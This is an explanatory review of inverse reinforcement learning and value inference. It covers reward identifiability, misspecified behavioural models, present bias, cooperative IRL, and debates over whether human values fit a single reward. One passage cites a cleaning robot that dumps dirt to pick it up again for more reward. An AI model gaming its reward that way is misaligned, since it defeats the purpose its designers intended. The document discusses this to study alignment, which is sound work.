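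In one experiment, the learner could choose among ten random 20-state environments, some similar and some very different. Villin and colleagues then trained policies on the learned reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss was 0.136 for the two-phase method, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for using only one of them. Behavioural cloning in a single environment had a loss of 0.200, so a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copy of the expert's policy.

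The best result, 0.126, came from the version without the warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a second experiment with 100 mazes, this version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach.

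### Could records of human behaviour do the same job?

Few people will let a researcher change their environment, but environments also change on their own. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert who adapts to such changes, an approach they consider especially relevant to economics and finance.

Not every change is informative, though. In the small bus example, all four rewards predicted the same response to a uniform rise in engine prices, so observing that response couldn't show which was right. Price changes can show how many units of reward a dollar is worth, but they can't remove the ambiguity from shaping. Banning an action can't remove it either, because equivalent rewards also predict the same behaviour when that action is unavailable.

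The extra observations must come from a setting where the same actions have different consequences. On the longer routes, where a fresh engine always wore out within a month, the four rewards gave different forecasts, so records from those routes would determine the reward up to a constant. We could also use them to test the anchor assumption that replacement costs the same for fresh and worn engines, which we can't test with the original log. In intensive care, observations with a sedative that wears off in half the time might help. A merely cheaper sedative wouldn't, because its effects on the patient would be the same.

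This works only if the reward itself hasn't changed, and real changes rarely affect only the dynamics. For example, longer routes burn more fuel, so they also raise the monthly cost of running a bus. Doctors may dislike giving a new sedative simply because it is unfamiliar.

The data offer a partial check on whether the reward is the same, because there are more equations than unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a value-distinguishing pair leaves $n(k-2)+1$ conditions that the two policies must satisfy if it is. In the bus example, the one condition links the two replacement rates on the longer routes. If replacement costs 4 and the extra fuel costs 1 a month, the manager would replace 24 per cent of fresh engines and 58 per cent of worn ones. No single reward fits both these rates and the original log, since a reward that fits the log and predicts 58 per cent for worn engines predicts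 about 8 per cent for fresh ones. An observer with enough data could therefore tell that something was wrong.

The check can't detect a manager who hasn't noticed that engines now wear out faster. He goes on replacing 10 per cent of fresh engines and 50 per cent of worn ones, just as a manager who ignores the future would. An observer who assumes that he has adapted will infer the reward of such a manager and see no sign of error. To avoid this, we could discard the records from the first months after a change, but the longer we wait, the more likely his costs or priorities are to have changed too.

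## What happens when the observed agent is not optimal?

People often fail to act optimally. They lose patience, repeat the same mistakes and overlook things, like the bus manager who hasn't noticed that his engines now wear out faster. We could allow for these failures if we knew how each person's aims lead to their choices, but we would usually have to learn that from the same choices we use to infer their aims.

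### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can infer an irrational agent's reward from its behaviour. They describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the reward and the planner $p$ is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the resulting policy $\pi=p(R)$ perfectly, but does not see $p$ or $R$. Any difficulty in inferring $R$ is therefore not due to a lack of data.

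Even so, the observer can't rule out any reward. For every policy and every reward, there is a planner that leads from one to the other, such as the planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. At least three very different people fit any deterministic policy:

- someone who cares about nothing and acts from pure habit;
- a rational person who looks only at the immediate reward, which is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
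- a perfectly irrational person who always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whose reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

The last two are mirror images, and every pair has one. Define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),$$

so a perfect maximiser of $R$ behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of $-R$. In the small bus example, a manager who enjoyed every expense that the real one dislikes, and who planned as badly as the real one plans well, would replace the same engines. He would also make the same choices on longer routes or at different engine prices. For a soft-optimal agent, a second environment could determine the reward up to a constant, but no number of environments can distinguish a pair from its mirror image.

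This matters for a machine that tries to serve the person. Regret is the value lost by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour.

### Does simplicity help?

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

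1. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy, because a short program can apply $p$ to $R$. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs above. These pairs are therefore about as simple as possible.
3. A sensible pair has to contain more than the policy. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, can change what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already says what people pay. A sensible pair must also say how much of each payment is a mistake.

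A preference for simplicity would then select one of the odd pairs. It also can't reliably separate the sensible pair from its negated version, since their programs differ by only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these basic operations are short. The third step is a conjecture, which they support by noting that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person. The claim about mirror images also depends on what counts as a small difference. If we halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to one. Such a prior could strongly favour $R$ over $-R$, or the reverse, only because of our choice of programming language.

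Other measures of complexity don't obviously do better. Adding running time makes little difference. Penalising only the planner or only the reward fails because each of the odd pairs has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex doesn't solve the problem either, because one could use the habit planner in some states and the made-to-order reward in the rest, in whatever proportion makes the two equally complex.

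### What could supply the missing assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that we can know what people want. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, and infer that we share assumptions we did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and soft-optimality is one example. A much weaker one, that people act for their aims more often than against them, is enough to exclude the mirror images, but not the person who is rewarded for doing whatever they do. To exclude that person, we need a restriction on the reward, for example that it depends on outcomes such as a patient's survival. Even then, we have to decide whether an odd choice is a mistake or an unusual taste.

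We could also ask people what they want. Formally, speech is just more behaviour, and a perfect minimiser of $-R$ would say the same things as a maximiser of $R$. Speech therefore helps only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. With that mild assumption, we can tell whether someone likes or dislikes pain, but it is less useful for details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's stated values depended on the order of the questions, and people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. People also tend not to notice their own biases.

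We could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet. Either she wants his money and has worked out that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has concluded from his confidence that he does. If we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. But we would first have to know what the variables in that procedure stand for, which is hard to work out in a human brain.

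We can learn a person's biases in tasks where we know the goal, such as a game they are trying to win, and then correct for those biases in other tasks. This works if we are right about the goal and the biases are the same in both kinds of task. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting from a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit. This assumes that people are not too far from rational, which may be true for driving but is doubtful for saving or dieting.

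### Which mistakes can a behavioural model survive?

Most researchers choose a simple behavioural model and accept that it is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the answer is still usable. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the way the agent really chooses. The observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ for the true reward $R^*$ and looks for a reward $R_h$ with

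$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$, whatever the true reward is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to give the same ranking of all policies. Robustness also requires that $f$ meet the chosen standard when it is correct, and that it be able to explain every policy that $g$ produces.

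The assumption of perfect optimality isn't robust to any mistake, even by the weaker standard, which requires only that the inferred reward have the right optimal policies. To identify those policies, the model has to treat the actions the agent takes in each state as exactly the best ones. The inferred reward then has the right optimal policies only if the agent did take exactly the best actions, which would make the model correct. An incorrect optimality model therefore always gives a wrong answer for some reward.

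Boltzmann rationality does much better. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally, and $\beta$ controls how consistent the choices are. Skalse and Abate prove that the model recovers the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. For example, if doctors give the best dose 40 per cent of the time and each of three others 20 per cent, the model correctly gives the best dose the highest value, no matter why the doctors vary. But if most doctors make the same mistake, the model gives the highest value to the wrong dose. By the stronger standard, the model is robust only to a wrong $\beta$.

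The soft-optimal model used in most of the field differs slightly, because its agent also earns an entropy bonus for future choices. Suppose one action ends the task with a reward of 1, while another leads to a room with five exits, each worth 0. Entering the room is the worse choice, but a soft-optimal agent values the five options at $\log5=1.61$, or 1.45 after discounting by 0.9, so it enters 61 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the room was better. By the stronger standard, the soft-optimal model is robust only to a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. By the weaker standard, it tolerates some other errors, but Skalse and Abate found no simple description of them.

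### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of these models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how large the resulting error can be. They measure the distance between two rewards by removing potential shaping, scaling what remains to the same length and comparing the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

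Suppose an agent can travel from A to C directly or stop at B on the way. We change the reward by adding 900 for going to B and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, the two changes cancel and its behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.89, the stop is worth 10 more than before, which decides the better route if the other rewards are small. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.89 sees the same behaviour under both versions of the reward, so they must give the same answer for both, even though the best route at 0.89 is different for each.

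Assuming the wrong dynamics has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If both also give each leftward move the negative of the matching rightward value, they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left, and the distance between them is 1. An observer who thinks the grid is dry infers the same reward function in both cases, so the inferred function must be at least 0.5 from one of the two.

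That argument holds for any error in the dynamics, however small, and the theorem for the discount factor is just as general. This is discouraging when the dynamics are unknown, because every estimate of them from system data is slightly wrong.

But the theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and when the error is small, the worst case requires extreme rewards, like the 900 and 1,000 above. In the small bus example, suppose we know that replacing an engine costs 4 and assume a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.9. The inferred running costs rise only from 1.08 to 1.12 for a fresh engine and from 2.55 to 2.63 for a worn one. With the replacement cost fixed, we can no longer add large amounts that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

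### Can a small error in behaviour reverse the reward?

A third theorem concerns small errors in the policy itself, whether from a slightly wrong model or from limited data. It covers every behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes to the policy, including Boltzmann rationality and soft-optimality. In these models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward almost all the way to its opposite.

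In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, the expert picked one action 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward would have picked it 50.2 per cent of the time. An error of 0.4 percentage points therefore reverses the inferred reward. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, since we can add a large shaping term that changes the size but not the behaviour.

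The reversal happens only when the agent is almost indifferent, so getting the preference wrong does little harm in the original environment. In that example, the harm came later, in a third environment where the same preference mattered much more.

How often such cases arise is an empirical question. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with a range of biases from behavioural psychology. Wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the recovered reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So improving a model may be worthwhile even if it will never be exactly right.

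### A present-biased person at the gym

Exponential discounting is an obvious assumption to improve. Psychological experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. With $k=1$ the weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The first step of delay halves the weight, and each later step reduces it by a smaller fraction. As a result, people can change their minds as time passes, which an exponential discounter never does.

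*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for 1. Exercising then gives a reward of $-16$ for the effort and $30$ one step later. The person can go home at any point for a reward of 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth $-1-\tfrac{16}2+\tfrac{30}3=1$, so it looks attractive. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16+\tfrac{30}2=-1$, so going home looks better.

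Someone who plans to buy a gym membership and exercise may later prefer to go home. What they do depends on how well they understand this. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A naive person buys it but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they won't exercise and doesn't buy it. The same reward and discounting lead to three different policies, so the observer needs to know which kind of person they are watching.

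Suppose the person is naive and chooses with Boltzmann noise, with $\beta=1$. They buy the membership 73 per cent of the time and, once at the gym, exercise 27 per cent of the time. Now an observer assumes exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9. We let the observer know that going home is worth 0 and that the later benefit is 30. The exercise rate implies a value of −1 for exercising, so the observer calculates

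$$r(\text{exercise})=-1-0.9\times30=-28.$$

The observer infers from the purchase rate that buying has a value of 1. The best next action seems to be going home, which is worth 0, so the observer concludes that $r(\text{buy})=1$.

The observer infers that exercise is almost twice as unpleasant as it really is and that the person enjoys paying for memberships. A machine that maximised this reward would buy a membership and never use it. Under the true reward, this is the only plan that costs money and brings no benefit. The inferred reward also predicts behaviour poorly. If the gym offered a contract that made exercise compulsory, the person would sign 73 per cent of the time, because the plan as a whole appeals to them at that moment, but the observer would predict 52 per cent.

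No other discount factor would make the exponential model fit this behaviour. With the true reward, someone who expected to go home from the gym would lose 1 by buying the membership, so an exponential discounter would never prefer to buy it and then leave it unused.

Assuming the right kind of discounting corrects these errors. But Skalse and Abate prove that, even if we know exactly how a person discounts, we generally can't infer from their behaviour what they would do if they discounted exponentially. The proof covers nearly all tasks with a limited number of steps, except when both ways of discounting treat the first step of delay alike.

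In the gym example, we can subtract 30 from the reward of both actions at the gym and add 15 to the reward for buying without changing what the naive person does. They halve any reward one step away, so the two changes cancel when they decide whether to buy. But with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, the plan to buy and exercise is worth 8.9 under the old reward and −3.1 under the new one. So we can't tell from the person's behaviour whether they would join the gym and exercise without present bias.

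### Agents that are still learning

Some agents choose badly because they don't yet know what is good for them. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much they enjoyed each film. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

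Their weakest assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss compared with always taking the best action goes to zero. The observer can then find the best action by copying the learner's latest choice. With a single state, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's. But in general, the observer can't recover anything else about the reward. For example, a learner that always picks the same film might love it and hate the rest, or might like all of them equally.

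The observer can recover more if the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the observer treat the frequency of each choice so far as if it came from an expert who had finished learning. Suppose a viewer chooses between two genres and truly prefers one by 2 units, which means choosing it 88 per cent of the time. They choose at random for the first 50 films and only then know their preference. After 100 films, the overall frequency implies a preference of only 0.8, but after 1,000 it implies 1.83, because the early random choices make up a smaller share of the total.

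The general bound confirms this. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error goes to zero. However, the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, and it requires a known $\beta$. When there are several states, it applies to the error in Q-values, so it doesn't identify the reward that produced them.

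### Information missing from the record

An expert can also look irrational because the observer knows less than the expert did. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If nobody recorded blood pressure, an observer using standard methods would conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

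Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how much information must be missing. Their method first fits one reward to all the recorded data, then freezes it and gives each patient a separate adjustment, made of local bumps in the reward for particular actions. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, so their average size estimates the least missing information that would make the decisions look optimal.

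They tested this on three simulated navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours and real intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure. In the chemotherapy simulator and the hospital data, they hid some variables from the method.

| Task | What the method could see | Actions matched without adjustments | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
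| Navigation, one hidden choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All variables but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
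| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden information mattered. The adjustments there were about the same size whether one hidden fact governed one choice or two, and more than twice as large when there were two separate facts. In the hospital data, adding variables that carry little information about treatment hardly changed the size of the adjustments, while adding all the recorded variables more than halved it. Their size therefore seems to reflect relevant information, not just the number of variables.

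The higher match rates are less impressive than they look, because the method fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then explains. It could explain a careless doctor's mistakes in the same way. Even with every recorded variable, the intensive care data needed substantial adjustments. Doctors may have seen things at the bedside that nobody wrote down, or they may have disagreed or made errors. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

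### Limited attention and foresight

People can also miss information that was in front of them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who first selects a set of objects to notice and then drives optimally as if nothing else existed. The driver is more likely to select a set if noticing those objects would lead to better driving, and less likely if the set contains more objects. The selection also depends on the driver's personal bias towards or against each type of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

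Standard inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong costs when a driver overlooks a hazard. Suppose an icy shortcut carries a 20 per cent chance of sliding into a parked car, and a detour costs 2. If the driver takes the shortcut, an observer who assumes optimality infers that a crash costs less than 10. But the driver may fear crashes very much and not have noticed the ice.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. Each driver had a different mix of three biases and made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenes. The method recovered biases about minor hazards such as cones better than biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers usually notice the car whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving.

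In these tests, Banerjee and colleagues gave the method the reward, and it inferred only the biases. It therefore solves only part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which is to infer both. A known reward is a reasonable assumption for driving, where most people want to arrive without crashing, but not when the agent's aim is uncertain. They also applied the method to scenes from real traffic, again with simulated drivers.

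Limited foresight is harder to separate from the reward, because every soft-optimal planner behaves like some agent that ignores the future. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that Evans and colleagues have inferred short-sightedness and preferences together, but this requires assumptions about the form of both.

Variation in an agent's foresight can help us recover its reward, just as observing two agents with different discount factors can. If an agent considers only the immediate reward when it is in a hurry, we can compare its hurried choices with its usual ones to see how much of its usual preference comes from what it expects later. This works only if we know which decisions the agent made in a hurry, and if hurry changes only its foresight and not what it wants.

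### Several imperfect demonstrators

Other people's inferior choices can also narrow down the reward, provided they want the same thing as the expert and we know roughly how much worse they do. In the two-state world, if an expert always moves from A to B and then stays there, we learn only that the reward for staying in A is at most a tenth of the expert's total, so it could be arbitrarily low. If we also know that a trainee who starts in A and always stays there gets a total at most 2 below the expert's, we can set a lower limit. The trainee's total is ten times the reward for staying in A, so that reward can be at most 0.2 below the upper limit.

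Without a limit on the loss, we could learn nothing from the trainee's behaviour, since the trainee could be making any mistake. The limit has to come from outside the demonstrations, and it is hard to obtain because we have to state it in units of the reward we are trying to find. A hospital may know that its trainees' patients stay two days longer on average, but to turn that into a loss, it must already know how much the doctors care about two extra days.

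## What does a recovered reward tell us about a person's values?

We might claim that a reward recovered from a person's choices predicts what they will do, describes what they want, or describes what they would endorse on reflection. Each claim after the first needs assumptions that the previous one doesn't.

Suppose Maya watches short videos in bed. When a video ends after midnight, she watches another 80 per cent of the time and otherwise puts her phone down. If we treat each choice on its own, give putting the phone down a reward of 0 and assume that she is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, another video has a reward of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

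If we assume that the soft-optimal formula will continue to describe her choices, we can predict them without knowing why she watches. If the app made her wait between videos and the wait reduced her reward by 1, she would continue 60 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust describe a commercial use of such predictions, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang inferred the rewards of people who read fiction in instalments. Their model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how the treatment group in a field experiment would behave. It also implied that the publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and giving the weaker ones away. The publisher can use this result whether or not the readers were glad to have read on.

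To say what Maya wants, we have to assume that the formula describes how she really decides. She may enjoy each video, or she may enjoy few of them but keep watching because she expects the next one to be better. She may also be too tired to stop the next video when it starts by itself. The value 1.39 is consistent with all of these cases, but it measures her enjoyment only if she watches because she enjoys the videos.

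We also need to value the alternative correctly. Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up a story has a reward of zero, however far the reader has got. Maya's alternative is sleep, which she needs more at two in the morning than at midnight. If we kept the reward for sleep at zero all night, we would mistake her growing tiredness for a declining interest in videos.

Now suppose Maya does enjoy every video and knows exactly how much sleep she loses by watching. She may still wish she enjoyed the videos less. Endorsement is a judgement about her own wants, and a reward for videos and sleep doesn't contain it.

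A longer record might reveal what she endorses. Suppose that at noon she can set a blocker that will make her put the phone down that night. A soft-optimal agent values having the choice between watching and sleeping at $\log(1+4)=1.61$, and she gets 0 with the blocker, so the model predicts that she will set it only one day in six. If she sets it most days, we could fit both choices with one reward only by supposing that she enjoys setting blockers, much as the observer at the gym had to suppose that someone enjoyed paying for memberships.

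Maya's choices don't establish that she endorses the one she made at noon, though that is the more natural reading. People also make overly strict plans at noon, such as crash diets, and are right to abandon them by evening. To decide which of her choices to trust, we need a view about when she judges well.

### Beliefs and preferences

A patient who refuses a drug may dislike its side effects or doubt that it works. The refusal is the same in both cases, but only the patient who doubts the drug would change their mind after seeing better evidence that it works.

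Maya's choices have the same ambiguity if she watches in the hope of a really good video. Let $p$ be the chance she gives the next one of being good, let $g$ be what a good one is worth to her, and suppose we know that each video costs her 1 in lost sleep. Her choices then tell us only that

$$pg-1=1.39.$$

Suppose she thinks that half of the videos are good, so $g$ is 4.77, but only one in ten is. An observer who assumes she knows the true odds will infer that $g$ is 23.9, five times its actual value. At those odds, another video is worth $0.1\times4.77-1=-0.52$ to her, so she would be better off sleeping, but a machine that relied on the observer's estimate would keep showing her videos.

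The ambiguity is larger in a whole environment. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a policy supplies $n(k-1)$ numbers, while beliefs about the transitions contain $nk(n-1)$. Even with two states and two actions, we would have to use two numbers to infer four beliefs as well as the rewards.

Rawat and Rust describe several ways to separate beliefs from preferences. Sometimes we can take the reward as known. Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. They assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and put some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs. They could then infer from the directions of the serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances. They attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. This approach can't be used to find the reward, because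 it has to assume one.

A more common solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. We can then estimate those beliefs from system data. Rawat and Rust point out that model-free methods make this assumption implicitly, because they use the recorded next states in place of what the person expected. In Maya's case, the assumption was wrong and multiplied $g$ by five.

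Experiments can also help if the person knows what has changed. Suppose the app accurately labelled some videos as having a one-in-five chance of being good, and Maya believed the label. She would watch 49 per cent of them if $g$ were 4.77 and 98 per cent if it were 23.9.

Some models replace rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs are correct, with an assumption about how people form beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention work in cognitive science that treats people as planners whose beliefs may be false. They also mention a study by Hoiles and colleagues that infers both YouTube commenters' rewards and their cost of acquiring information.

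### The case for learning from choices

The idea that choices show what people want comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference. It is appealing partly because people often misstate their objectives when they try to specify them directly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also cites the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up, whose best policy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again.

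People's choices also reflect trade-offs that they would struggle to write down. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters, that weighs traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The quality of the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

Economists go further and use recovered preferences to judge which policies are good for people. Gillingham and colleagues inferred the preferences of Danish car owners from how they behaved under very high taxes on new cars. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. "Better off" here means having a higher recovered reward, so the conclusion assumes that this reward measures what is good for people as well as predicting what they do. That assumption may be reasonable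 for buying a car, which people do rarely and with some thought, but it is less reasonable for what Maya does at one in the morning.

Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what these are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, formalise this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows its parameters $\theta$. The robot therefore does better by learning about $\theta$, and the human does better by helping it learn.

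This changes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot doesn't adopt the human's reward as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. Second, the human can act differently because the robot is watching. For example, they might take longer to make coffee so they can show the robot where the spare beans are.

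A small example shows how much a person can gain by teaching a robot what she wants. A woman values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. She can make two items in any combination. The robot sees what she makes and can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is below a half, estimate it at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more.

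In general, she should make one of each if $1+50>92(1-\theta)$ and $1+50>92\theta$, that is, when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Maya could teach her app in the same way. She could influence what the app offers on hundreds of later nights by putting the phone down on a night when she would slightly prefer another video.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid. A simulated human steered a robot for half the time, and then the robot acted alone from a random position. An expert human went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching human also visited other good places. Across 500 random reward functions, with three or ten features, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better after teaching. These simulated humans could calculate what the robot would infer, which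 real people may find difficult. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that doing a task nearly optimally may be easier than teaching it optimally.

The original method also assumed a rational human and was slow to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation exponentially and relaxes the assumption of rationality. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught, and the robot did better by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

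### Is there one reward to find?

In the cooperative game, the robot is uncertain about $\theta$ but certain that a fixed $\theta$ exists. Most research on aligning AI with human values makes similar assumptions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79 per cent never said what values are, 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute, and 87 per cent relied on maximising a utility function. They also classed 53 per cent as treating values as static, but this figure is much less certain because pairs of readers agreed on that question only about half the time. The sample may also overstate the role of preferences, because Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback.

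In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that no utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function ranks all outcomes on one scale, while Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Suppose Maya can either sleep or keep up with her sister abroad by watching the videos her sister sends, and neither seems better to her. If the two had equal value on a single scale, an extra minute of sleep would settle the choice, but if they have no common measure, it may not.

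The usual technical answer is to keep several objectives separate and discard an option only if another beats it on every objective. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose among the remaining options, whether by weighing the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. This objection is fair for a machine that runs someone's life, but it matters less for one with a narrow task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a local setting, although no single utility function represents them all. Such a system could choose a good video when Maya asked for one and a good time for her alarm, without having to decide how much her sister matters relative to her sleep.

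Finding a reward that fits Maya's choices doesn't settle this dispute, because the logarithm of her policy would fit them even if she had no common scale and decided by tossing a weighted coin.

### From what people choose to what they ought to have

Spizzirri's second objection comes from David Hume, who observed that facts alone don't imply what ought to be done. Someone who chooses A over B may be acting on a deep commitment, on a whim or under social pressure, or may have misunderstood the options. Observing more of the person's choices can help distinguish these causes. But even if we knew that Maya watches because she wants to, it wouldn't follow that a machine should help her watch.

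We could state a moral premise openly, such as that a machine should give people what they want, and use behaviour only to work out what that is. Spizzirri objects that this just moves the problem, because choosing the premise is itself a choice about values. That is true, but it applies to every method, including asking people directly. An explicit premise has the practical advantage that others can see it and reject it. A machine built to serve the wants Maya has at noon would differ from one built to serve her wants at midnight, and people can argue about which is better.

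Maya could also tell us how to resolve conflicts between her wants. Spizzirri answers that such higher-level preferences are values too and can also conflict. But they don't always conflict. If Maya consistently says that her noon plans should take priority, a machine can use that as guidance, even if philosophers have not found a final way to settle conflicts between values. Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, might hope that rich enough data would reveal those facts. As Spizzirri notes, we would still need to know how to tell whether our estimate matched those facts or only reproduced people's biases.

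### Preferences that change

Values also change with circumstances. Suppose Maya watches another video 80 per cent of the time in January and 50 per cent in June, after starting a new job. A model with one fixed $\theta$, fitted to equal numbers of choices from both months, would predict 65 per cent, which is wrong for both months.

We could add her job to the state so that one fixed reward covers both months. This works if we know which circumstances matter and have recorded them. But if we add a new circumstance whenever she changes her mind, no behaviour could show that her values had changed.

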